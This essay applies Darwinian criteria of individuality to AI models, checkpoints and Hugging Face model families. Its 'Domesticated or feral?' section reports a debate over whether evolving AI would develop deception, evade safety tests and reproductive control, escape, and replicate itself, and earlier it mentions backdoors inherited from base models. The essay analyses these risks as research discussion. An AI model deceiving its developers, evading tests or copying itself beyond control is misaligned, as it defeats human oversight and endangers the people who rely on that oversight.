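# Darwinian criteria of biological individuality applied to AI populations

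## What does natural selection need in order to act on a group?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because their bearers survive longer or reproduce more. Charles Darwin described it for organisms. Biologists have argued for most of a century about whether it also works on smaller and larger things, such as genes, cells, insect colonies and species. They call anything it works on a unit of selection. Philosophers of biology have proposed several tests, called the Darwinian criteria of biological individuality, for when a body of cells or a colony of ants is one such unit rather than a crowd of smaller ones.

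The criteria may apply outside biology. AI developers run many copies of a model at once, make new models from old ones and withdraw models that are no longer useful. Darwin's argument rests on copying, descent and unequal success, so we can ask whether a population of AI models evolves by natural selection and, if it does, whether a group within that population could itself be a unit of selection.

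In this debate, a member is a lower-level thing, and a collective is the higher-level thing it helps to compose. A cell is a member of an animal, and a bee is a member of a colony. The terms are relative, so a bee is also a collective of cells.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population will evolve for as long as three things hold:

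1. Its individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. The contribution that parents make to later generations correlates with the contribution that their offspring make (heritable fitness).

Fitness here means expected reproductive success, so a fast, healthy deer that lightning kills before it breeds still had high fitness. A claim about fitness is incomplete unless it specifies what counts as an offspring and over what period, which is easy to settle for a deer and much harder for a herd. A trait is heritable when offspring resemble their own parents in it more than they resemble the rest of the population. Lewontin's third condition of 1970 concerns the inheritance of fitness itself. His 1985 restatement, reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*,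 requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait, and that is easier to check because it doesn't involve counting grandchildren.

The list omits several things that people associate with Darwin, including genes, a struggle over scarce resources and the size of the thing being selected. Lewontin remarked that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes, the rest of the cell or culture. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more food than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. If "population" replaces "individual" in the list, the conditions describe one population gaining ground on the others in its species.

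In the house mouse, selection acts on a single gene at three levels at once. A male with one copy of a variant called *t* and one normal copy would be expected to pass *t* to half of his sperm, but about 85% of his effective sperm carry it. Selection among chromosomes therefore favors *t*. Selection among individual mice works against it, because males with two copies are completely sterile. Selection among groups also works against it. House mice live in very small breeding groups, where one or two males dominate a territory, so often every male in a group has two copies, and the group dies out along with its copies of *t*. From the evidence available in 1970, Lewontin judged that the species' genetic make-up resulted from these three forces, all powerful and roughly equal in strength.

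Considered on their own, the groups of mice meet the conditions fairly well. They differ in how common *t* is, the difference affects which groups last, and a group that buds off a new one will tend to pass on its own mix of genes. The evidence for the last condition is the weakest, since Lewontin described groups of mice going extinct but hardly described them founding new groups that resemble the old. Still, a group can qualify in principle, because Lewontin counts as a unit of selection any entity of a kind that varies, differs in reproductive success because of the variation, and passes the variation on.

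Groups can meet the requirements for natural selection even when selection among them has little effect. Lewontin drew on a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which equates the rate at which a population's mean fitness rises with the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem fails in several circumstances, such as when a type's fitness depends on how common the type is, but Lewontin thought it was still right that heritable differences between the units at a given level limit how fast selection can act there. The speed of selection also depends on how quickly those units are born and die. Both factors usually make selection among groups slow. Immigration and mutation disrupt whatever character a group has, and a group typically outlasts many generations of its members, so selection among the members goes through many rounds for each round among the groups.

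Selection among groups can have more effect when groups turn over quickly. Myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities introduced to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within years it had become milder. Lewontin explained this by treating the viruses inside one rabbit as a group. Mildness gives a virus no advantage inside a single rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, so a group that kills its host quickly has little time to spread.

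Lewontin could find only two well-documented cases of selection between groups, the mice and the virus. Evidence has accumulated since then, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024) reports that laboratory, field and breeding experiments have found selection between groups to be extremely effective at producing evolutionary change. Its author, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, has long argued for selection above the level of the organism, and the entry notes very active disagreement in the field. For AI, one should therefore ask whether the three conditions hold, and also how fast a proposed group turns over compared with its members and how closely a new group resembles its parent group.

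### Replicators, interactors and bearers of adaptations

In the mouse example, the word "unit" refers sometimes to the gene, which cells copy, and sometimes to the mouse or the group, which lives or dies. Richard Dawkins distinguished these two meanings in the 1970s, and the philosopher David Hull revised the distinction in 1980. In Hull's version, a replicator passes on its structure directly when it replicates. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and how it fares there affects which replicators leave more copies. Suppose some deer in a herd run faster than others and escape more predators. The deer are the interactors, and the genes that make them fast are the replicators. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classifies DNA as a replicator but not a chicken, because a chicken does not replicate itself as a whole.

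To find what caused an evolutionary change, one has to look at the interactors. Every such change eventually shows up as a change in the numbers of genes, and genes are the best place to record it because they are copied so faithfully and sit at the bottom of the hierarchy. But that record does not identify the cause. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, say that treating the gene as the real unit of selection on these grounds confuses bookkeeping with causality.

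Lloyd adds a third role to the scheme, the bearer of adaptations, which she calls the "manifestor". An "adaptation" can be a trait that selection has made more common or one that selection has built up over many rounds, and only the second kind makes something a bearer in Lloyd's sense. When industrial pollution favoured dark peppered moths, they became common, but they had existed before and nothing about their biology was new. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated selection produced beak shapes outside the range of the ancestral population. A honeybee's barbed sting kills the bee that uses it but protects the colony, so Suárez and Lloyd, in *Units of Selection*, assign the adaptation to the colony.

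A group can thus be an interactor without having any adaptation of its own. Gould and Lloyd made this point against David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, who had described higher-level units as organisms with harmoniously coordinated parts and had claimed that nobody would be interested in group selection if it never produced group-level adaptations. Gould and Lloyd argued that this view confuses the process of selection with one of its possible products. Their logic seems right. But evidence that a collective is an interactor does not show whether it will come to look *designed* for its own success, which is the question that interested Wilson and Sober.

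Some philosophers resist the division into roles. Peter Godfrey-Smith, as Suárez and Lloyd report, holds that "unit of selection" has one meaning and that the units are the members of a Darwinian population, a collection with variation, differential reproduction and heredity. The two vocabularies translate fairly well. Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, matches the interactor to Lewontin's first two conditions and the replicator to the third. A unit in the older, single sense is then something that plays both roles, though Prieto denies that it has to be an individual.

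Bodies and colonies arose through evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which units that once survived and reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. The cells of an animal descend from free-living cells, and the sterile workers of an ant colony descend from solitary insects that each bred. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, points out that selection can potentially act on both the old units and the new one at once during a transition, so a theory of transitions needs a theory of levels. The results of transitions also differ. Lewontin objected to the common remark that sterile workers are merely parts of one large individual, because the workers and the queen, unlike the cells of a body, are not genetically identical.

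### The working parts of an AI population

An AI model of the kind discussed here, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output falls short of some target, and adjusting the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a file containing a saved set of weights, so anyone who has it can make an exact copy and load it on another computer.

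Each running copy of a checkpoint is an instance, with its own task and its own context, meaning the text and other material available to it at the time. Two instances of one checkpoint have identical weights but may behave quite differently, because one is reading a contract and the other is correcting a program. Most instances last only as long as their task, and their ending does not affect the checkpoint.

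Developers get new models from old ones in several ways. In fine-tuning, they train an existing checkpoint further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In distillation, they train a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first, so the second can acquire much of the first one's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. In retraining, they run the training process again, from the beginning or from an earlier checkpoint, with new data or a changed method. A lineage is a line of models that descend from one another by any of these routes or by plain copying. A developer deploys a checkpoint by making it available to users and retires it by withdrawing it. Unlike a dead organism, a retired model may stay on a disk for years and run again later.

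The biological roles can be easier to separate in AI populations than in a deer. Developers copy the weights, which look like replicators, while an instance, or perhaps the product that many instances jointly provide, interacts with users and succeeds or fails with them. Distillation fits this division less neatly because it passes on behaviour without passing on the weights. Suárez and Lloyd allow for a looser kind of heredity in biology too, in which each generation recreates a trait without copying a replicator or handing on any material.

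### Which collectives are candidates?

At least five kinds of group are worth testing. For each, it helps to ask first what its members are and what an offspring group of the same kind would look like, because a group with no conceivable offspring cannot meet Lewontin's third condition.

| Collective | Members | A possible "offspring" |
|---|---|---|
| Team of cooperating instances | Instances that divide up one task | A new team with the same make-up and working arrangements |
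| All instances of one checkpoint | Every running copy of the same weights, whether or not the copies interact | The instances of a successor checkpoint |
| Family of derived models | Checkpoints that descend from a common ancestor | A branch that starts a family of its own |
| Product line | The models that a firm offers under one name | A second line that the firm splits off from the first |
| Firm with its models | Staff and computers as well as checkpoints | A spin-off, or a new firm that takes over its methods |

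The instances of one checkpoint share their weights much as the cells of a body share a genome, but thousands of them may work for separate customers and never exchange a message, whereas a body's cells live or die together. The members of a team work closely together but may come from different checkpoints, or even different developers. A firm differs from both because many of its members are people. A finding that selection acts on firms would not be new to economists and might reveal little about AI.

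The candidates also overlap. One instance can belong to a team, a checkpoint's population, a product line and a firm at once, just as a gene belongs to a mouse that belongs to a group. Gould and Lloyd note that in such hierarchies, sorting at a higher level always changes the numbers at lower levels, while sorting at a lower level may leave the higher levels unchanged. When a species dies out, for example, its organisms and their genes are lost too. So if a firm fails and its models vanish with it, the drop in the number of instances is not evidence of selection at the level of instances.

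Whether selection could act on one of these collectives as a unit is a separate question from whether the collective has a mind or interests that count morally. Selection acted strongly on the group of viruses in a single rabbit, yet nobody credits that group with a point of view. A mule almost never leaves offspring, but it plausibly has a mind and can suffer. So a team of AI instances could pass every Darwinian test without having interests, and a team that failed them all might still have moral standing.

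## Do AI models and their copies form a Darwinian population?

Most accounts of how a collective becomes a unit of selection start from members that could already evolve by natural selection, such as free-living cells. A population can change a great deal without natural selection, so change among AI models does not by itself show that they meet this condition. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) provides the most detailed tool for judging whether a population can evolve by natural selection.

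### Minimal and paradigm populations

According to Godfrey-Smith, short lists of conditions such as Lewontin's are meant both to cover every genuine case of evolution by natural selection and to describe a mechanism that is easy to understand (O'Connor 2012, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). Simple lists leave out real cases, and covering every case makes a list too unwieldy to explain much.

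Godfrey-Smith combines a weak definition of a Darwinian population with a scale. *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* (Abrantes 2011) summarizes his minimal concept, which is close to Lewontin's list and requires only some heritable variation in traits that affect reproduction. A Darwinian individual is any member of such a population, so nobody has to settle beforehand whether the members are individuals in some deeper sense.

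Populations that meet the minimum criteria range from marginal to paradigm cases, in which selection can build new and useful structures such as an eye. Body cells are a marginal case. Songs on the hit parade may be another, according to Dennett's contribution to Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), a symposium also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

Five parameters largely determine where a population falls on the scale. The first, H, is the fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents. When H is very low, copying errors break up useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. The second, V, is the abundance of variation. If all members are alike, it makes no difference which ones reproduce.

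The third parameter, α, measures competition, or how much one member's reproduction reduces another's. The bacteria in Lewontin's flask have a low α because they have food to spare, so the slower strain keeps multiplying even as its share shrinks. Matthewson (2015) argues in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm populations, though not the only important one.

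C is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, a map on which similar variants lie close together and height represents fitness. When C is high, small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, so a population can improve step by step. A population with low C gets stuck on poor variants because no gradual path leads to better ones. Software often has this problem. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that copy themselves with heritable variation. The first version copied itself so well that selection had little to improve, so the researchers built a deliberately poor copier and let that evolve. Because ordinary program code is difficult to evolve, they then had to find places where a mutation would change the program gradually instead of breaking it.

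The last parameter, S, is the extent to which differences in reproduction depend on the members' intrinsic properties. Burian's (2010) review of the book gives the example of twins, one of whom is killed by lightning before having children while the other has many, a difference that their intrinsic properties do not explain. If most reproductive success is like this, the population drifts at random and good traits have no particular tendency to spread. Location, like luck, can lower S. A germ-line cell can have descendants in the next generation while a skin cell can't, and Dennett and colleagues note that the two differ in location rather than in any intrinsic property.

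All five are hard to measure. Fidelity may vary from trait to trait, so a single value for H could mislead. O'Connor also imagines two populations, one with a moderately smooth landscape throughout and one whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. They could have the same average C but would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith replied that one can retreat to "high", "intermediate" and "low" and treat the whole scheme as an aid to thought. O'Connor is right that coarser scores don't help with her two landscapes, because neither is obviously the "high" one. The scores below are rough in the same way, and the reasons for them matter more than the scores themselves. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and modify them.

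| Parameter | Instances of one checkpoint | A family of derived open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| H (fidelity of heredity) | Near perfect for the weights, close to nil for anything an instance picks up while running | High overall, lower for some traits |
| V (variation) | Almost none that is heritable | High |
| α (competition) | Low | Low to intermediate |
| C (smoothness) | Nothing to measure without heritable differences | Uncertain, with some large jumps |
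| S (intrinsic character) | Very low | Uncertain, perhaps intermediate |

### Instances of one checkpoint

A grove of quaking aspen can consist of thousands of trees that all grew from one root system. Botanists call each tree a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet. Some biologists hold that only genets count as individuals in evolution, so they count a new ramet as growth, not reproduction. The ecologist Daniel Janzen took the idea further with dandelions, which produce seeds without sex. He described all the dandelions of one clone as a single long-lived organism, in effect a very large tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith is more permissive and treats reproduction as a matter of degree.

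Running instances are like Janzen's dandelions. By his way of counting, a developer who starts a thousand more instances of a checkpoint has enlarged one individual rather than given it a thousand offspring. The instances are more uniform than the plants. Godfrey-Smith points out that ramets, the separate units of a clonal plant, are never quite identical because mutations build up as cells divide, and that two branches of an old oak may have been diverging for hundreds of years. Instances have exactly the same weights, and whatever one picks up from its context is normally lost when its task ends.

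The instances of a checkpoint also lack parents. Godfrey-Smith's working definition of reproduction requires that one or more specific earlier individuals be the main cause of a new one of the same kind. The checkpoint produces all its instances, and they produce no others, however well they do their jobs. Without heritable variation or parentage, the instances don't meet even the minimal concept of a Darwinian population. If selection acts here, it acts on the checkpoint, and the instances are something like scattered parts of its body.

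An exception arises when instances leave notes for later ones or write the instructions that new ones start with. Contexts can then pass from one instance to the next with small changes, and some may spread more widely than others. But the notes and instructions then look more like the Darwinian individuals than the instances that read them do.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes the much broader claim that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are monolithic entities that cannot generate it. This fairly describes one checkpoint and its instances, but not what happens once thousands of people start to modify that checkpoint.

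### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on model families comes from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. Its users make new models from old ones mainly by fine-tuning a model, quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory), attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or merging the weights of several models. When they upload the result, they can add a tag that names the model or models it came from.

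In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees. One of the smaller trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model made by IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two of the 18 have children. Some other lineages on the platform run to nearly 40 generations.

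To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short text that records such things as the model's licence, its task and the languages it supports. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one for each term, which was larger if the term was frequent in that text and rare across the platform. For two models with lists *v* and *w*, the similarity is

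*v* · *w* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖),

which is 1 when the terms have the same relative weights in both texts and 0 when the texts have no terms in common. They repeated the analysis with two other measures, and again on model cards, the pages of documentation that developers write for their models. They restricted it to fine-tuned models, which are more likely than quantized ones to have descendants, and left out merges so that no model had more than one parent.

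Models from the same family were considerably more alike than models paired at random, and resemblance generally weakened as the number of generations between them grew. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child were a copy of its parent with a few random changes, two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, so each should be closer to the parent than to the other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are frequent and mostly go in the same direction.

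Individual traits tended to change in consistent directions. Derived models had a different licence from their parent in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, and 84% of these changes fit a single ordering of the common licences, broadly from restrictive or commercial to more permissive. The recorded task changed in 23% of cases, also mostly in a consistent direction. Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English.

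Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from the platform's record-keeping, because the metadata includes a tag naming a model's parent, which siblings share and their parent lacks. The model cards give the same general picture, but software writes many of them, and about 30% of derived models' cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A larger difficulty is that metadata can change independently of the model it describes. A developer can edit a model's licence field without changing its weights, or retrain the model heavily without updating the field.

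### Heredity in the models themselves

Researchers have looked for heredity in the models themselves rather than in their labels. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of examples, the model comes to assign those examples a higher probability. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) shows that a child model inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples. The researchers used this inheritance to reconstruct family trees without access to the weights, and tested their methods on 25 trees.

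*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists other things that models inherit from a base model, including most of its knowledge, its cultural defaults, the way it divides text into pieces, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. Fine-tuning commonly changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights. The list also includes the licence, since the base model's terms bind whatever people make from it. Together with the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues counted, this suggests that some developers change the licence on models they are not free to relicense.

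Fidelity can be much lower for a particular trait, and it depends on what one measures. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten training generations in three lineages. The trait passed by subliminal transfer, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output doesn't openly display it. The trait appeared in 55.6% of sampled responses in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. None of 300 responses from the original base model expressed it, so the later models did inherit it. But a probe that looked for the trait in the models' internal activity still registered about 57% of the first teacher's level in the tenth generation, at two of the three depths tested. Measuring behaviour would therefore give this lineage a lower H than measuring internal activity, which illustrates O'Connor's objection.

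Heredity is also strong for some kinds of ability. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same Hugging Face records to trace vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. Of the fine-tuned children of vision-language models, 65.9% were also vision-language models, compared with 0.218% (50 of 22,928) of the fine-tuned children of text-generating models. The ability to handle images mostly entered open model families through a few new founders and then spread among their descendants.

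Cebrian's result also bears on C. Developers can make many small changes through fine-tuning, but moving from text to images seems to take more than that, because it requires new data and extra components. About 60% of vision-language releases have no recorded parent, but these founders may be less isolated than they look. Many vision-language models reuse the language part of an older model, so the records probably omit some ancestry.

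Merging raises a different question about ancestry, because a merged model has several parents. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers more than 2.5 million models, gives the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose parents include both a language model and an image model. Merging is fairly common among text models. Cebrian counts 11,594 merging links from text-generating parents, compared with 22,928 fine-tuning links, though a single merged model can account for several links.

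A population can be Darwinian even if its members each have several parents, as in sexual species. It is harder to count a population as Darwinian when its new members have no definite parents. Godfrey-Smith considered people who copy whichever behaviour is most common around them. According to Abrantes, he concluded that these behaviours would form no lineages, since no single earlier behaviour is the parent of a later one. A merged model has identifiable parents, but a model trained from scratch on web text, some of it written by dozens of older models, is closer to the person who copies the most common behaviour.

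### Change that is not selection

Families of open-weight models thus have heredity and much heritable variation. Laufer and colleagues interpret the consistent drift of traits from parent to child models as a response to environmental pressures, such as a market for English-language products. That may be so, but the drift is natural selection only if models with some version of a trait leave more descendants than models without it. If every developer who fine-tunes a model also switches it to a permissive licence, permissive licences will become common even if models that have them leave no more descendants than others.

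Evidence on licences suggests that the two processes can work in opposite directions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with open-use licences has declined, mainly in favour of licences with acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain uses. So licences loosen from parent to child while users move towards models with tighter terms, presumably because the most popular new founders have such terms.

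In work on human culture, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish models of any change in a population's makeup over time from the narrower class in which selection causes the change. They argue that people partly reconstruct what they learn, so transmission can itself push culture in a direction. Developers deliberately direct change in this way when they fine-tune a model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution in AI, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Both can occur in one model family, and a record of how traits change over time won't show how much each contributed.

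Competition among these models is real but fairly mild. Unpopular models can stay on the platform at little cost, even when their rivals are popular. The scarce resources are the attention and computing power of the people who might build on a model. The ten largest families on Hugging Face grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth would follow this pattern if rivals had drawn developers away, but also if everyone who wanted a derivative had already made one.

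### How far does a model's success depend on the model?

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that model lineages form a Darwinian population. It defines a model's fitness as its performance across many benchmark tasks. But performance is a trait, and it contributes to fitness only if better-performing models leave more descendants because they perform better. The parameter S measures this dependence, so defining fitness as performance assumes that S is high.

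A test of the assumption has to specify what counts as an offspring. Derived models are better candidates than downloads, because a download makes another copy of the same checkpoint, which is growth rather than reproduction on Janzen's account. Downloads are the easiest to count, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) attributes more than 3 billion to about 1,500 open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. Counting derived models instead changes which model ranks first. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model is a small detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

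Downloads may depend partly on presentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compares popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones consistently had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and software. When popularity was measured by downloads, a program using 31 such features would rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time. None of its main predictors appears to be a direct test of quality. Its accuracy fell when the researchers trained it on one group of models and tested it on another. The result doesn't show that good documentation causes success, since capable teams probably produce both better models and better documentation.

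*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) looked at a 30-day snapshot of text-generating models and found that the most downloaded ones were mostly small and permissively licensed, and not necessarily the ones users liked most. Size is intrinsic to a model, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so their popularity counts towards a high S even if they aren't especially capable. Whether the licence is also intrinsic depends on what counts as the individual. It is part of the model's circumstances if the individual is the set of weights, but if the individual is the whole package on the platform, including documentation and terms, the licence is a heritable trait and raises S.

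The example of the twins and the lightning suggests a cleaner test, which is to find nearly identical models in different circumstances and compare how many descendants they have. Cebrian's list of the most prolific vision-language parents contains such a pair. Google's gemma-3-4b-it has 51 recorded vision-language children, and a compressed version of it, uploaded by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, has 52. The compressed version needs less memory, which is an intrinsic advantage. But people who follow Unsloth's ready-made instructions also tend to start from Unsloth's upload, and that default doesn't depend on the model's intrinsic features.

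A model can also leave many descendants partly because it appeared early, when developers had little else to build on. A single early model accounts for 28.2% of all recorded fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the leading founders' share fell as alternatives appeared.

Firms' private models have no public family trees, so the same comparison is impossible for them. Users of these models also respond to price and brand, and the firm decides which checkpoint its product runs by default. When it changes the default, instances of the new checkpoint replace most instances of the old one, even for users who would have preferred the old one. The old checkpoint's prospects then depend on where the firm has placed it, much as the skin cell's depend on its place in the body.

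## Does it matter that developers do the copying and retraining?

No model in these families reproduces on its own. People copy the file, choose which checkpoint to train further and usually decide what the training should change. Many living things also need outside machinery to reproduce, so this dependence on people doesn't by itself seem to rule out natural selection.

### Viruses, bananas and checkpoints

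Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, reproduce with their own machinery and have no parts that can reproduce. Collective reproducers, such as animals and bee colonies, have parts that can also reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, rely on something else to copy them. A virus has no machinery for making proteins, so the cell it infects builds the new viruses. Godfrey-Smith still allows viruses to be Darwinian individuals, because each new virus has a definite parent and the differences between viruses affect how many copies they leave.

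Checkpoints are scaffolded reproducers. Like a virus outside a cell, a checkpoint file does nothing until some machinery reads it, and every copy has a definite parent. The comparison works less well for what causes the copying. A cell copies a virus because of the virus's own features, such as a surface protein that lets it in and genes that redirect the cell's machinery, whereas a computer copies a useless checkpoint as readily as a good one. A checkpoint's contents affect whether it is copied only because people see what the model does and decide whether they want more of it. Many viruses also carry the gene for the enzyme that copies them, so how accurately they are copied can itself evolve, but nothing in a model's weights affects how accurately a computer copies the file.

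An AI model may be more like a seedless banana than a virus. Cells have evolved defences against viruses, but growers plant offshoots of the banana because people like the fruit. Varieties that growers prefer leave more descendants because of heritable differences between the plants. Lewontin's conditions can therefore hold even when another party does all the copying, though that party then has great influence over which traits succeed.

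### Breeding and design

Breeding is a form of selection, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with domestic plants and animals. A pigeon fancier might breed only from the birds with the broadest tails. Tail breadth varies among the birds, affects how many offspring they have, and is inherited by those offspring. The fancier is the part of the environment that determines which birds breed. The tails become adapted to the fancier's taste but may be a burden elsewhere.

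Developers can also make the variants they want, while a fancier has to wait for an unusual tail to appear. A developer can make a model better at law by training it on legal documents. Like the licence changes on Hugging Face, such training can make a trait common without selection. Selection does play a part when the developer trains ten candidates and continues with the one that scores best. The more candidates a developer discards because of their heritable traits, the more of the improvement is due to selection. A firm's records of its abandoned training runs would therefore be better evidence of selection than the models it releases.

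### Domesticated or feral?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue from biology and decades of experiments with evolving computer programs that selfish replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

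They don't consider breeding safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their reasons. Farmers have selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect whether humans can control their breeding. But developers select models for cognitive ability, which might help a model deceive them or escape. Imperfect control of reproduction also selects for AIs that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The three researchers conclude that humans need complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

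The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that evolvable AI is domesticated, not feral, and so not yet a Darwinian threat. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry calls the reply a condensed version of an earlier essay. The two sides partly agree. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the view of Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. Boudry and Simon Friederich had already conceded in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, according to Stuff.

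The remaining disagreement is about whether breeding will keep AI docile and whether the breeders will keep control. Boudry's central premise is that intelligence doesn't by itself bring selfish preferences. One reader of his blog compared AI to a child who has learned not to take cookies while anyone is watching. Boudry answered that the child already wants cookies because evolution gave it an appetite, whereas an AI's preferences have to be programmed or bred into it. The reader objected that training might breed in such preferences, since it rewards achieving an outcome, and wanting the outcome is often the best way to achieve it. Boudry's premise may therefore be true and still not reassuring, because it leaves open which preferences developers are breeding unintentionally.

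Another reader pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. There is no wild AI, so an escaped model would start out with whatever docility its developers had given it. This is a good reason to expect mild behaviour at first, but a weaker one after a population has copied itself for many generations, because selection would then favour whatever traits helped the copying.

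Boudry also cites computer viruses and worms, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet because an industry hunts them down. This is evidence that self-copying software can remain no more than a nuisance for decades. It is less informative about programs that can redesign themselves, which is what worries Müller and colleagues. They suggest that a language model could work out which functions it needs in order to replicate, then find and add the code.

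The comparison with antibiotics holds only if evading a safety test leads to more copies or descendants of a model, whereas a resistant bacterium benefits at once because it goes on dividing. Evasion could have this effect without any escape if developers release the model because it passed, so the argument is most plausible in the breeder scenario. The ecosystem scenario depends largely on whether models can sustain themselves. Official evaluations through 2025 found that leading models could do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves but would probably not manage the whole process unaided outside a test.

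Two kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. If evasion of tests became more common in a line of models that developers select for ability, even as they tried to select against evasion, that would count against Boudry. Müller and colleagues' worry about escape would look weaker if unauthorised copies that go on to produce further copies remained rare while models became much more capable.

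### Updating a model in place

Retraining raises a different doubt. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual, as two ancient microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he describes one kind of AI as having "persistence without descent". Such a system takes in information from its users, its developers retrain it, and it keeps the improvements but has no offspring. Rainey thinks present-day language models broadly fit this description. They may change which humans do well, but as long as the combination of human and AI doesn't reproduce, it remains largely outside Darwinian individuality.

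The obstacle is the lack of reproduction, not the artificial material. Rainey describes two other routes that would supply it. AI lineages could start to replicate and form lasting partnerships with people, or institutions could ensure that every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. In the second case, people and their AIs would vary, reproduce and pass on traits as pairs. (Rainey also suggests that AI could give businesses a way to reproduce.)

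A single system can nevertheless become well adapted without reproducing. Suppose a lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a particular phrase. If every correct letter stays in place once it appears, the same search takes about ten minutes at worst, even though there is only one lock and nobody copies it. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calls this process cumulative selection and gives conditions for it that parallel Lewontin's.

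| Lewontin's conditions for natural selection | Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection |
|---|---|
| Individuals in a population differ | The features of one entity vary randomly over time |
| Variants survive and reproduce at different rates | Some states of the entity persist longer than others |
| Fitness is heritable | Variation is slow enough that earlier gains last |

One of Arthur's examples is Pando, a single grove of quaking aspen. New trees come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, and those in good soil last longer, so the grove gradually becomes concentrated where conditions suit it. This would not happen if new trees could come up anywhere. In another example, the sex ratio of a single group of animals settles near equality without any rival groups. A team of AI instances might likewise become better organised over time without competing against other teams or founding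 new ones.

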